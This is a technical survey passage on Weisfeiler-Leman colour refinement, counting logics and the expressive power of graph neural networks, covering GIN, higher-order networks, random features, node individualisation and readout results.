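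A tree F with m edges has 6 · 2^m homomorphisms to the two triangles and the same number to the ring. In either graph, the first node of F can map to any of the six nodes, and each further node can map to either neighbour of its parent's image. Counting homomorphisms from trees therefore cannot distinguish the two graphs. Counting them from a triangle, which has treewidth 2, does distinguish them, because there are twelve homomorphisms to the two triangles and none to the ring.

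Dvořák's theorem guarantees that a distinguishing F exists, but F may be very large. Tim Seppelt showed earlier that an F with at most 2^(O(n^(k+1))) nodes is enough for graphs with n nodes. Lichter and Vinall-Smeeth prove that for every k of 3 or more, some pairs of graphs with about n nodes need an F with 2^(Ω(n^(k/2))) nodes, where the best previous lower bound was only about n^(k/2). (O and Ω mark upper and lower limits, up to a constant factor.) Counting small patterns of the kind Dvořák's theorem uses therefore cannot distinguish these pairs, although k-WL can. The graphs encode an inconsistent system of equations laid out on two long grids. The grids meet at many crossings, and at each crossing the inconsistency can pass from one grid to the other. The tree decomposition of F has to branch at every crossing to follow it, and this repeated branching makes F exponentially large.

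Different choices of patterns give different relations between graphs, and the difficulty of checking them varies widely. Curticapean, Neuen and colleagues (2026), in *A Dense Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm for Deciding Bounded-Cliquewidth Homomorphism Indistinguishability*, note that an algorithm can check in almost linear time whether two graphs have equal counts for all trees, but no algorithm can decide this for all planar graphs. Their algorithm handles patterns of bounded cliquewidth, a counterpart of treewidth for graphs with many edges. It colours tuples of sets of nodes, and for every k, its two-dimensional version distinguishes some graphs that k-WL cannot, but it takes exponential time.

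### Symmetric computation and polynomial time

The 1992 construction also showed that fixed-point logic with counting cannot express every graph property that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide. This logic extends first-order logic with counting by adding loops that repeat a definition until nothing changes. A conventional algorithm reads a graph as a string, which puts the nodes in an order that the algorithm can use to break ties. A logical formula has no such order and must treat isomorphic graphs alike. For each sentence of fixed-point logic with counting, there is a fixed k such that the sentence can separate only graphs that C^k separates. The construction gives, for every k, a pair X and X̃ that C^k cannot separate, so no single sentence can distinguish the two graphs in every pair, although a polynomial-time algorithm can.

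Blass, Gurevich and Shelah (1999), in *Choiceless Polynomial Time*, proposed a stronger model of computation that still avoids arbitrary choices. A choiceless program cannot pick one node from a set of equivalent ones, so it must process all of them in parallel, within a polynomial bound on the total work. With a counting operation added, the model can decide everything that fixed-point logic with counting can, as well as a padded version of the Cai-Fürer-Immerman problem, which that logic cannot. It was still unknown in 2025 whether the model can decide every property that a polynomial-time algorithm can, and Pago (2025), in *Choiceless Polynomial Time*, listed it among the candidates for doing so.

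In October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers by an internal model, and two groups of them concern these subjects. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists one group, family 243, as "Separating choiceless counting from polynomial time and witnessed choice". According to this title, there is a polynomial-time property that choiceless computation with counting cannot decide, which would answer the open question in the negative. The title also covers a separation from witnessed choice, in which a program may pick one of several options after exhibiting symmetries that exchange them.

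The title of Family 133, "The computational complexity of Weisfeiler–Leman refinement", gives its subject but no theorem. The known algorithm for colour refinement takes time proportional to (n + m) log n on a graph with n nodes and m edges. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports complete proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, for 42% of the 372 problems in the release. The collection marks formalised results family by family, so the overall share does not show whether the results in either group have been formalised.

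## Graphs that message-passing networks confuse, and ways past the limit

Message-passing GNNs and colour refinement can distinguish exactly the same pairs of graphs. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* (Morris, Ritzert and colleagues, 2018) and *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) proved this independently, and both appeared at conferences in 2019. Colour refinement sets a limit on what these networks can distinguish, whatever their weights, and suitable weights reach that limit.

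### Equal colours give equal vectors

Let cₜ(v) be the colour of node v after t rounds of refinement, and let hₜ(v) be its vector after t layers. The limit states that for all nodes u and v, in the same graph or in different graphs,

cₜ(u) = cₜ(v) implies hₜ(u) = hₜ(v).

The proof is by induction on t. For t = 0, the colour and the vector both encode only the node's label. Now suppose the claim holds for t, and u and v have the same colour after round t + 1. By the definition of refinement, u and v already had the same colour after round t, and their neighbours had the same multiset of colours. We can therefore pair each neighbour of u with a neighbour of v of the same colour. By the induction hypothesis, the two nodes in each pair have equal vectors, and so do u and v. The next layer applies the same functions to the same inputs at u and v, so the new vectors are equal too.

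The argument works for any way of aggregating and combining vectors, as long as all nodes use the same functions and the order of the neighbours doesn't matter. It also applies to whole graphs. If two graphs have the same number of nodes of each colour, their final vectors form the same multiset, so any output the network computes from that multiset is the same for both. Adding a readout to every layer doesn't separate such graphs, because the global sum in each layer is also the same for both.

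### A network as fine as the colours

The converse requires a network that always gives nodes of different colours different vectors. Summing neighbours' vectors makes this possible if the vectors work like digits. A small example illustrates Grohe's version of the proof by Xu and colleagues. The graphs have at most five nodes, each either red, encoded as 1, or green, encoded as 10. A layer adds a node's own code to twice the sum of its neighbours' codes, so a red node with two green neighbours gets 1 + 2 · 20 = 41.

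The number 41 determines the node's colour and how many neighbours it has of each colour. The units digit is odd, so the node is red, and the node accounts for the whole digit, so it has no red neighbours. The tens digit is 4 and each green neighbour adds 2 to it, so there are two green neighbours. The digits never overflow because a node has at most four neighbours, which limits each digit to 1 + 2 · 4 = 9. For graphs with up to n nodes, base 2n also works, with one digit for each colour.

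The feedforward part of the layer must then replace each of these numbers with a new code for the next round. Graphs with at most n nodes produce only finitely many such numbers, so some continuous function maps each number to its new code. By the universal approximation theorem, a feedforward network can approximate this function closely enough to keep the codes distinct. After t layers, nodes with different colours therefore have different vectors, and a final sum using the same kind of code separates the graphs.

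Xu and colleagues use a different factor to tell a node from its neighbours. Their Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) computes

h′(v) = MLP( (1 + ε) · h(v) + sum of h(w) over all neighbours w of v ),

where MLP is a feedforward network with a hidden layer. If the codes are rational and ε is irrational, no change in the neighbours' sum can compensate for a change in the node's own code. With ε = 0, a red node whose only neighbour is green gets the same vector as a green node whose only neighbour is red. In the experiments this hardly mattered. GIN with ε = 0 fitted the training data as well as GIN with a learned ε, and its test accuracy was slightly higher.

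Several earlier designs had no hidden layer and applied only a linear map and ReLU, without a bias, before summing. Such a design cannot separate the multisets {{1, 1, 1, 1, 1}} and {{2, 3}}, because both sums are 0 when the weight w ≤ 0 and 5w when w > 0.

Morris and colleagues instead write down the weights explicitly. They represent colours by linearly independent vectors, such as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the sum over a node's neighbours gives the count of each colour. A linear map turns these counts into the base-n digits of a single number. The layer then compares this number with thresholds between the possible values, and each comparison yields 1 or −1. With a constant coordinate added, three different neighbourhoods give the vectors (−1, 1, 1), (−1, −1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1). These are again linearly independent, so the next layer can repeat the step. Two ReLU layers can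 replace each set of comparisons.

Grohe compares the two constructions. The networks of Morris and colleagues have size polynomial in n and use integers whose length in bits is linear in n. The proof by Xu and colleagues covers more activation functions, but the size of the network and the length of its codes may be exponential in n. In both cases the weights depend on n, so this half of the theorem is non-uniform.

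Xu and colleagues also assume that node labels come from a countable set. If labels can be any real numbers, a single sum is not enough even for two neighbours, because no continuous function f gives a different value of f(a) + f(b) for every multiset {{a, b}}. Two sums, a + b and a² + b², do determine the multiset. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) reports the general result that a node needs as many aggregators as it has neighbours.

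GIN is still used, for example as the basis of a graph-clustering method in *Alleviating Limited Effectiveness and Multi-Class Collapse in Deep Graph-level Clustering* (2026). According to the paper, summation guarantees that different multisets get different sums, but this is true only for networks whose weights produce suitable codes, because different multisets of numbers can have equal sums.

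### What mean and maximum lose

Many GNNs take the mean or the maximum of the neighbours' vectors instead of the sum. The table shows what each gives for three pairs of neighbourhoods, again with 1 for red (r) and 10 for green (g):

| Neighbourhoods | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| {{r, r}} and {{r, r, r}} | 2 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| {{r, g}} and {{r, r, g}} | 11 and 12 | 5.5 and 4 | 10 and 10 |
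| {{r, g}} and {{r, r, g, g}} | 11 and 22 | 5.5 and 5.5 | 10 and 10 |

The mean depends only on the proportions of the colours, and the maximum only on which colours occur, so no other encoding of the two colours would separate the pairs on which either fails. Xu and colleagues prove that, with a suitable encoding, the mean separates any two neighbourhoods with different proportions, and the maximum separates any two with different sets of colours.

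Taking the mean loses all information about the structure of an unlabelled graph. If all nodes start with the same vector, the mean of the neighbours' vectors is that same vector at every node with a neighbour, so all nodes keep equal vectors in every layer. Xu and colleagues tested this on Reddit discussion threads, where nodes are users and an edge means that one user replied to the other. The task was to identify the community that a thread came from. With identical starting vectors, networks that used the mean scored 50.0% with two communities and 20.0% with five, the same as guessing. GIN with ε = 0 scored 92.4% and 57.5%.

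When the researchers supplied each node's number of neighbours as a label, the mean network improved to 71.2% and 41.3%. It could in principle then recover the sum by multiplying the mean by the number of neighbours, but training did not close the gap. The choice between sum and mean matters less when nodes carry informative labels. On PTC, a set of 344 chemical compounds, the mean network scored 66.6% and GIN 64.6%, a difference well within the variation between test runs.

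### Two hydrocarbons with the same colours

Even with the best aggregation, a message-passing network cannot separate graphs that colour refinement confuses. Schwarzentruber gives a chemical example, the hydrocarbons decaprismane and dodecahedrane. Both have 20 carbon atoms, each bonded to three others. In decaprismane, the carbon atoms form two rings of ten, one above the other, with each atom bonded to its counterpart in the other ring. In dodecahedrane, they sit at the corners of a regular dodecahedron.

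All carbon atoms in both molecules have the same surroundings, so colour refinement gives them all the same colour in every round. Including the hydrogen atoms doesn't help distinguish the molecules, because every carbon atom is bonded to exactly one. A message-passing GNN that receives only the atoms and bonds must therefore predict the same value for both molecules for any property, such as melting point. Extra input, such as measured bond angles, could separate them.

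The molecules differ in their rings. Decaprismane contains rings of four carbon atoms, while the shortest rings in dodecahedrane have five. The C^3 sentence

∃x ∃y ( x ≠ y ∧ ∃^(≥2)z ( E(x, z) ∧ E(z, y) ) )

means that two different nodes have at least two common neighbours, as opposite corners of a ring of four do. It is true of the carbon skeleton of decaprismane and false of that of dodecahedrane. The third variable makes the difference, as it did for the ring of six and the two triangles.

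### Networks on tuples of nodes

Higher-order networks get the extra variables by computing a vector for every k-tuple of nodes. Grohe describes such a network, a k-GNN, as an ordinary message-passing network on a larger graph whose nodes are the k-tuples. The starting label of a tuple records the labels of its entries, which entries are equal, and which are joined by edges. The larger graph has k types of edge, and an edge of type i joins two tuples that differ only in their i-th entry.

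Both halves of the theorem apply to the larger graph. Colour refinement on this graph is the oblivious version of k-WL, so k-GNNs separate the same pairs of graphs as C^k and folklore (k−1)-WL. A 3-GNN can therefore separate the two hydrocarbons. It stores one vector per triple of nodes, or a million vectors for a 100-node graph, and each triple has 297 neighbours. For a graph with n nodes, memory grows as n^k and the number of messages per layer as n^(k+1).

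In 2019, Haggai Maron and colleagues proposed a different architecture that reaches the power of C^3 with only n² vectors, one for each pair of nodes. The network arranges these vectors into n × n matrices and multiplies the matrices. The (u, v) entry of a product is the sum, over all nodes w, of the (u, w) entry of the first matrix times the (w, v) entry of the second. The network therefore combines the two replacements that use the same w, as folklore 2-WL does but oblivious 2-WL does not.

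Morris and colleagues saved memory by using sets of k nodes instead of tuples, which reduces the million triples in a 100-node graph to 161,700 sets. They also tested a local version, in which two sets exchange messages only if they differ in one node each and an edge joins those two nodes. Their hierarchical network first computes vectors for single nodes and then uses them as input for pairs and triples.

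On QM9, a dataset of 133,385 small molecules with twelve computed properties, the higher-order variants reduced the mean absolute error by an average of 54% compared with the ordinary network, which works on single nodes. This average uses the best variant for each property. The error fell by 98% for enthalpy and by 4% for the dipole moment, but did not fall for one orbital energy. Adding layers to the ordinary network to give it as many parameters as the higher-order variants did not help. The gains may not come from molecules that the ordinary network confuses, because the input included bond lengths, which already distinguish many molecules.

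No fixed k is enough for all graphs. Every k-GNN, whatever its weights and number of layers, gives the same output for the two Cai-Fürer-Immerman graphs that C^k cannot separate. An n-GNN can separate all non-isomorphic graphs with n nodes. However, separating the Cai-Fürer-Immerman graphs requires k to grow in proportion to n, so the number of k-tuples grows faster than exponentially in n.

A small k can be enough for restricted inputs. Grohe notes that 4-GNNs can express every property of planar graphs up to any given size, because folklore 3-WL identifies all planar graphs. Both hydrocarbon skeletons are planar, so this result covers them.

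### Node identifiers

Giving every node a different number as part of its label separates graphs with much less memory. If the nodes of the six-node ring and of the two triangles are numbered from 1 to 6, each node's vector can encode its own number and those of its neighbours after one layer. Together these vectors list all the edges, which is enough information for a final feedforward network to tell the ring from the triangles. The same holds for any two non-isomorphic graphs, including those of Cai, Fürer and Immerman. Memory stays proportional to n, although the network that processes the list may have to be very large.

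The limit no longer applies because the proof assumed that nodes start with equal labels, and now every node has a different one. But the numbers are not part of the graph, so the same ring can be numbered in many ways, and for some weights the network gives different outputs for two of these numberings. A network can still be invariant under renumbering if its weights happen to compute a property such as "contains a triangle", but the architecture no longer guarantees this. Checking it directly would require comparing all n! numberings of each n-node graph.

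An invariant rule, which depends only on the graph, cannot always give every node a different number. In the six-node ring, some rotation carries any node to any other, so the rule must give all six nodes the same number. Giving the nodes of such a graph different numbers requires an arbitrary choice.

A canonical numbering keeps outputs about whole graphs from depending on arbitrary choices in numbering the nodes, because it makes isomorphic graphs identical once they are numbered. Outputs for single nodes may still depend on those choices. Computing a canonical numbering is at least as hard as testing whether two graphs are isomorphic, since we could number both and compare them. The best general isomorphism test in Schwarzentruber's 2025 notes takes quasipolynomial time, exp((log n)^O(1)).

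Without a canonical numbering, identifiers avoid the limit of C^k only because the network's output can depend on how the nodes are numbered. Averaging the output over all numberings could restore invariance, but a graph with n nodes has n! of them. Random features replace this average with a random sample, and individualisation tries marking only a few nodes at a time.

### Random features

With random node initialisation, each node draws one or more random numbers, for example uniformly between 0 and 1, and adds them to its starting vector. These numbers serve as identifiers because two nodes almost never draw the same one. To detect a triangle, a node can send its number to a neighbour, which passes it on to a third node. If the third node can pass the number directly back to the first, the first node lies on a triangle.

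The output is now a random variable, so Grohe adapts the definition of expressing a property. A GNN expresses a property if there are constants ε and δ, both below 1/2, such that with probability at least 1 − δ the output is at least 1 − ε when the property holds and at most ε when it does not. In 2021 Ralph Abboud and colleagues proved that for every property of graphs or nodes and every n, some GNN with random initialisation and readout expresses the property in this sense on all graphs with at most n nodes.

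In the proof, the random numbers single out every node, so a C^2 formula can describe the whole graph. The network then implements one long "or" over the descriptions of all graphs with the property. The proof shows that such a network exists but gives no practical bound on its size, and the result is non-uniform.

Networks with random features keep a weaker form of invariance. Isomorphic graphs have the same distribution of outputs, and therefore the same expected output, but two runs on the same graph can give different outputs. Soeteman and ten Cate (2025), in *Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks with Hierarchical Node Individualization*, call this invariance in expectation. Repeating the computation and taking a majority vote makes errors rarer if the trained network's error probability δ is below 1/2. The theorem does not guarantee that training finds such a network.

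### Marking one node at a time

The architecture of Soeteman and ten Cate keeps exact invariance by trying every choice of node. They adapt an idea from programs that test graphs for isomorphism, which single out a node, refine the colours, and repeat. A network of depth 0 is an ordinary GNN. A network of depth d consists of a network B of depth d − 1 and an ordinary GNN C, and it works as follows:

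1. For each node v, add a coordinate to all starting vectors that is 1 at v and 0 elsewhere.
2. Run B on the marked graph and keep only the vector that it computes for v.
3. Append this vector to v's original vector.
4. When all nodes have their new vectors, run C on the unmarked graph.

Let B be a network in which each layer replaces a node's mark with the sum of its neighbours' marks. If v lies in a triangle, its value starts at 1 and becomes 0, 2 and 2 after one, two and three layers. In the ring of six, it starts at 1 and becomes 0, 2 and 0, so depth 1 is enough to separate the two graphs. Depth 1 also separates the hydrocarbons. After four layers, the value at the marked carbon atom is 19 in decaprismane and 15 in dodecahedrane, because each ring of four through the atom adds 2.

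The matching logic is graded hybrid logic. It extends graded modal logic with an operator ↓x, which gives the current node the name x. In the formula

↓x. ◇◇◇x,

each ◇ means "some neighbour satisfies". The formula is true of a node if three steps along edges can lead back to it, which means that the node lies on a triangle. Soeteman and ten Cate prove that networks of depth d separate exactly the pairs that formulas with at most d nested ↓ operators separate.

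Two 16-node graphs that Grohe uses as an example show what a second mark adds. In the first, the nodes are the squares of a 4 × 4 board, and an edge joins two squares in the same row or column. The second is the Shrikhande graph. In both, every node has six neighbours and any two nodes have exactly two common neighbours. 2-WL cannot tell them apart.

Marking one node v does not separate the two graphs, because in both, each neighbour of v is adjacent to v, to two other neighbours of v and to three further nodes, and the remaining nine nodes also look alike. But the six neighbours of v form two triangles in the first graph and a ring of six in the second. Marking a neighbour of v as well reduces the problem to the earlier example, so a network of depth 2 separates the graphs. In experiments, networks of depth up to 2 separated graphs of this kind that 3-GNNs cannot, and also improved predictions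 on ZINC-12k, a benchmark of molecules.

At depth d the network processes about n^d marked copies of the graph, and with l layers at each level it sends on the order of l · n^(d+2) messages. But it can process the copies one after another, so it needs to store only (d + 1) · n vectors at a time. For 100 nodes and depth 2, it stores 300 vectors, compared with a million for a 3-GNN. A faster variant gives B only the part of the graph within a fixed distance r of the marked node, but loses some separating power.

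Networks of depth n separate all non-isomorphic graphs with n nodes, but no fixed depth works for every n. A formula with d nested ↓ operators translates into C^(d+2), the counting logic with d+2 variables, using d variables for the marked nodes and two for moving along edges. Every network of depth d therefore gives the same output for a pair of non-isomorphic Cai-Fürer-Immerman graphs that C^(d+2) cannot distinguish.

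### Networks on cells and complexes

Topological neural networks add new objects to the graph before message passing starts. They work on a combinatorial complex, which consists of nodes and cells. Each cell is a non-empty set of nodes and has a whole-number rank, which is never lower than the rank of any cell inside it. In a molecule, atoms could have rank 0, bonds rank 1 and rings rank 2.

Each cell receives messages from four neighbourhoods. For a bond, they are:

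- its two atoms (the boundary);
- the rings that contain it (the co-boundary);
- the other bonds that share a ring with it (upper adjacency);
- the other bonds that share an atom with it (lower adjacency).

Adding a cell for each face of the two hydrocarbon skeletons gives decaprismane ten cells with four bonds each and two with ten bonds each, while dodecahedrane gets twelve cells with five bonds each. A single layer that counts the bonds of each cell then separates the molecules. This separation depends on the step that finds the faces. If that step follows a rule that doesn't depend on the names of the atoms, the network remains exactly invariant, but it has more objects to process.

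Akbari and colleagues describe the matching logic, called topological counting logic or TC_k. A message between two bonds in the same ring depends on the other bond and the ring, so the network aggregates over pairs of cells. TC_k has k variables and therefore uses a quantifier for pairs, ∃^N(x, y) φ(x, y), which means that at least N pairs satisfy φ. The corresponding refinement algorithm, k-CCWL, colours k-tuples of cells. In each round it goes through all pairs of further cells, substitutes each cell of the pair at every position of the tuple, and records how all k + 2 cells are related.

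The main theorem of Akbari and colleagues states that for k of 2 or more, k-CCWL, the logic TC_(k+2) and a game with k + 2 pebble pairs separate the same complexes. For k = 1, which covers ordinary topological networks, the matching logic is the part of TC_3 whose quantifiers range only over neighbouring cells. They also prove that for every k there are complexes that k-CCWL separates and (k−1)-CCWL does not, so here too no fixed k separates all complexes. k-CCWL takes time on the order of n^(2k+2) for n cells, which is n⁶ for k = 2.

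The paper also states that k-CCWL is only as powerful as k-WL on complexes with only nodes and edges. For k = 2, this conflicts with the main theorem. TC_4 has enough variables to express that some four nodes are all adjacent to one another. Each row of the 4 × 4 board is such a set, and the Shrikhande graph has none, yet 2-WL cannot separate the two graphs. The update rule of 2-CCWL also separates them in its first round, because it records the relations among four cells at once.

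For k = 1 there is no such conflict. On a graph without cells larger than edges, the colour of an edge depends only on its own label and the colours that colour refinement already gives its two endpoints. An ordinary topological network therefore separates more graphs than a GNN only if the complex contains cells of rank 2 or higher.

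## Graph properties that one fixed network can decide

The networks that match colour refinement grow with the graphs they must separate. In practice, a developer trains one network and applies it to graphs of many sizes, so we also need to know what a single set of weights can compute correctly on all of them. Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020) studied this question for node properties in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*. They say a network decides a property if, for every graph and every node v, it outputs yes at v exactly when v has the property.

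A GNN with a fixed number of layers and no readout cannot decide some simple properties, such as "x is red and some node of the graph is green". Suppose the network has L layers and the graph is a path of L + 2 red nodes. Recolouring the last node green changes the correct answer at the first node, but the network's answer there stays the same because the two nodes are L + 1 edges apart. A network with more layers can handle this path but fails on a longer one. If no path connects the green node to x, no number of layers is enough.

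### Networks without readout and graded modal logic

Graded modal logic has the same restriction to nearby nodes. Its formulas start from colours such as Red(x) and combine them with "not", "and" and

∃^(≥N)y ( E(x, y) ∧ φ(y) ),

which means that at least N neighbours of x satisfy φ. Barceló and colleagues proved that a GNN without readout can decide a first-order property of nodes if and only if some formula of graded modal logic expresses that property.

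The proof that such networks can decide no other first-order properties uses the unravelling of a node v, the tree of all walks that start at v. Two nodes have the same unravelling to depth L exactly when colour refinement gives them the same colour after L rounds. A GNN therefore gives the same answer at any two nodes whose unravellings agree at every depth. By a 2019 theorem of Martin Otto, if a first-order formula α(x) is not equivalent to any formula of graded modal logic, then there are two finite graphs with nodes v and v′ whose unravellings agree at every depth, although α is true of v and false of v′. No GNN can decide α, because it would have to give different answers at v and v′.

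The property "x lies on a triangle" is an example, since colour refinement gives the same colour to a node of a triangle and a node of a six-node ring. This half of the theorem holds for every way of aggregating and combining vectors.

### A formula compiled into weights

The other half of the theorem is a recipe for turning a formula into a network. Take "at least two neighbours are red and none is blue":

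φ(x) = ∃^(≥2)y ( E(x, y) ∧ Red(y) ) ∧ ¬∃y ( E(x, y) ∧ Blue(y) ).

Each subformula gets its own coordinate in the node vectors, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The activation function is truncated ReLU, σ(z) = min(max(0, z), 1). Let Sᵢ be the sum of coordinate i over the neighbours of a node. Every layer applies the same updates:

| Coordinate | Subformula | New value |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x is red | σ(h₁) |
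| h₂ | x is blue | σ(h₂) |
| h₃ | At least two neighbours are red | σ(S₁ − 1) |
| h₄ | At least one neighbour is blue | σ(S₂) |
| h₅ | No neighbour is blue | σ(1 − h₄) |
| h₆ | φ | σ(h₃ + h₅ − 1) |

All the non-zero weights are 1 or −1, and the biases are 0, 0, −1, 0, 1 and −1. In general, "at least N neighbours" needs the bias 1 − N. At the start, h₁ and h₂ encode the node's colour and the other coordinates are 0. For a green node with two red neighbours and one blue neighbour, φ is false, and the network computes:

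| After layer | h₃ | h₄ | h₅ | h₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After layer 2, h₆ is wrong because it was computed from the value h₅ had before h₅ reflected the blue neighbour. From layer 3 on, every coordinate is correct. The general proof allows one layer per subformula, which is always enough.

The truncation makes these weights work on graphs of every size. A node with a thousand red neighbours has S₁ − 1 = 999, and σ turns this into 1, the same value that a node with two red neighbours gets. Networks with ordinary ReLU can also compute σ, because σ(z) = max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1).

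GNNs can also decide properties that first-order logic cannot express. Grohe gives the example of whether a node has twice as many red neighbours as blue ones. If S₁ is the number of red neighbours and S₂ the number of blue, the network can compute σ(1 − |S₁ − 2S₂|), which is 1 if S₁ = 2S₂ and 0 otherwise. Graded modal logic cannot express this property because each formula can compare counts with only finitely many fixed numbers. The theorem therefore covers only those properties decided by GNNs that first-order logic can express.

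### Every C^2 property, with a readout

A readout gives each node the sum Tᵢ of coordinate i over the whole graph, and Barceló and colleagues proved that this is enough to decide every property of nodes that C^2 can express. Their proof uses the fact that a C^2 formula can treat nodes differently only according to whether they are x itself, a neighbour of x, or neither. An older theorem of Carsten Lutz, Ulrike Sattler and Frank Wolter shows that the formula can be rewritten so that each quantifier ranges over one of the eight combinations of these groups.

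Suppose coordinate k records whether a node satisfies ψ. For "at least N nodes other than x and its neighbours satisfy ψ", the update is

σ( Tₖ − Sₖ − hₖ − N + 1 ).

It subtracts the values for the node and its neighbours from the total for the graph. The other seven cases are similar. A single readout in the last layer is also enough in principle, but that layer must then decode a description of every node's neighbourhood from numbers built from products of primes.

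The researchers also trained networks on the property "x is red and some node is blue". About 20% of the nodes in their data had this property. On paths, a network with one layer and a readout classified every node correctly, including in graphs larger than those in training. Without a readout, a seven-layer network classified only 89% of nodes correctly, even on the training data. On random graphs, where distances are shorter, the seven-layer network reached 97%.

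They then tested nested statements about how many non-neighbours have some property. With one level of nesting, networks with readout again reached 100% accuracy. With three levels, the three-layer network reached 82% on the training data and 75% on larger graphs, although suitable weights exist for a network with enough layers. Readout did not improve results on a standard benchmark of protein interactions.

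### First-order properties beyond C^2

Barceló and colleagues left open whether networks with readout can decide any first-order properties outside C^2. Hauke and Wałęga (2026), in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2*, a paper first released in 2025, proved that they can. Their example on directed graphs is the property that the edges form a strict linear order, so that the nodes can stand in a row with an edge from each node to every later one. First-order logic expresses this with three variables, because transitivity involves three nodes at once:

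∀x ∀y ∀z ( E(x, y) ∧ E(y, z) → E(x, z) ).

A network can avoid checking transitivity by comparing numbers of incoming edges. In its first layer, each node with n incoming edges computes 10ⁿ. In the second, each node adds up these values over the nodes that have an edge to it. For a linear order of four nodes, the results are:

| Node | Incoming edges | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|---|
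| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 100 | 11 |
| 4 | 3 | 1000 | 111 |

A readout then tests whether the nodes all have different first values and whether each node with n incoming edges has a second value of n ones. If both conditions hold, the node with n incoming edges receives them from exactly the nodes with 0, 1, …, n − 1 incoming edges, so the graph is a linear order.

To show that no C^2 formula expresses the property, Hauke and Wałęga weaken colour refinement so that it counts repeated colours only up to a bound c. With c = 2, the multiset {{7, 7, 7, 3}} becomes {{7, 7, 3}}. Their version also collects the colours of non-neighbours and treats the two edge directions separately. They prove that two nodes have the same colour after ℓ rounds exactly when they satisfy the same C^2 formulas of quantifier depth at most ℓ whose counting quantifiers use numbers up to c.

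Take any C^2 formula, let ℓ be its depth and c its largest number, and set n = ℓc + 1. Let G be the linear order on the 2n + 1 nodes v₋ₙ, …, vₙ, and let G′ be the same graph with the edge from v₋₁ to v₁ reversed. G′ is not a linear order, because v₋₁, v₀ and v₁ form a directed cycle. In each round, the bounded procedure can tell apart only c more nodes at each end of the order. After ℓ rounds the three middle nodes still share a colour, so reversing the edge changes no node's colour, and the formula has the same truth value in both graphs.

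C^2 as a whole separates G from G′, because in G′ all three middle nodes have exactly n incoming edges, while in G only v₀ does. But a formula that uses this difference must contain the number n, which grows with the graph. The network instead compares the nodes' in-degrees with one another, however large they are.

Hauke and Wałęga extend the result to undirected graphs by replacing each directed edge with a path of three edges whose two middle nodes have different labels. The order of the labels records the direction.

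Their networks use powers of ten and special readouts, which standard layers cannot compute exactly. Funk and Kojelis (2026) removed the need for these in *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout*. They proved that a directed graph with n nodes is a strict linear order exactly when it has n(n − 1)/2 edges and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 directed walks of two steps. For example, a directed cycle of three nodes has three edges, the same number as a linear order on three nodes, but it has three two-step walks instead of one.

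Sums are enough to compute all these numbers. Adding 1 over all nodes gives n, adding n over all nodes gives n², and one more readout gives n³. Two rounds of aggregation and then a readout give the number of walks. A six-layer network with ReLU activations and only sums can therefore decide the property.

The proof requires nodes with many neighbours. Funk and Kojelis show that if the number of neighbours per node has a fixed bound, the first-order properties these networks decide are exactly those expressible in graded modal logic extended with "at least N nodes of the graph satisfy φ". The same holds on all graphs if the aggregation over neighbours ignores repetitions beyond some fixed number, even with an unrestricted readout. A network therefore needs unbounded aggregation over neighbours to decide first-order properties outside C^2. Funk and Kojelis leave open which first-order properties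 networks can decide with an unbounded sum over neighbours and a bounded sum as the readout. *Expressive Power of Deep Homomorphism Networks over Relational Databases* (2026) states that no known logic describes exactly what sum networks with readout can decide, even on graphs with a bounded number of neighbours per node.

### Logics that calculate with numbers, and TC0

Grohe uses a stronger logic to bound what GNNs can compute, including properties outside first-order logic. First-order logic with counting, FO+C, has variables that stand for whole numbers, whereas graded modal logic has only fixed numbers. FO+C can also add, multiply and compare the results of counts. Its guarded fragment, GFO+C, restricts quantifiers over nodes to the neighbours of the current node. GFO+C can express "x has an even number of neighbours" by stating that the number of neighbours equals z + z for some number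 z.

Grohe's uniform theorem shows that if a single GNN without readout has rational weights and piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU, every node property it decides is definable in GFO+C. Such networks can decide every property that graded modal logic can define, and some that it cannot define, such as whether a node has twice as many red as blue neighbours. They cannot decide whether a node's number of neighbours is even, although GFO+C can define this property.

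His second theorem gives an exact match for families of networks with a separate network for each graph size n. It rests on these assumptions:

- The weights may be any real numbers.
- The number of units plus the sum of the absolute values of all parameters is at most polynomial in n.
- The number of message-passing layers and the depth of the feedforward networks inside them have a fixed bound.
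- Piecewise-linear functions with rational coefficients can approximate the activation function efficiently. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh qualify, but squaring and sine do not.

Such families decide exactly the properties definable in GFO+C with built-in relations. These are arbitrary relations on numbers that a formula may use, and they correspond to choosing a new network for each size. Every property these families decide is therefore in TC0, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with majority gates.

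With random node features and a readout, the families decide exactly the properties in TC0 if the answer only has to be correct with probability at least 3/4. The random numbers almost always put the nodes in an order, which lets the network process the graph as a circuit would process a string. Conversely, circuits can decide whatever the families decide, because repeating the computation makes errors so rare that, for each graph size, one choice of random numbers works for every input and can be built into the circuit.

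An earlier theorem showed that networks with random features can express every property of graphs up to any given size, but it allowed the networks to be exponentially large. Grohe's result shows how much less networks can express when their size and depth are bounded. It leaves open what networks with random features can express without a readout.

### The activation function

For one fixed network, whether ReLU or sigmoid is better depends on the task. The choice makes no difference to Grohe's families, because they can use different weights for each graph size.

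Sigmoid has the advantage in separating inputs. In *On the Power of Graph Neural Networks*, Khalife and Basu (2023) study trees in which the root has m children and child i has kᵢ neighbours, counting the root. Two rounds of colour refinement separate the roots of two such trees if their multisets of kᵢ differ. Any fixed network whose activation function consists of finitely many polynomial pieces, as ReLU does, fails to separate at least one such pair.

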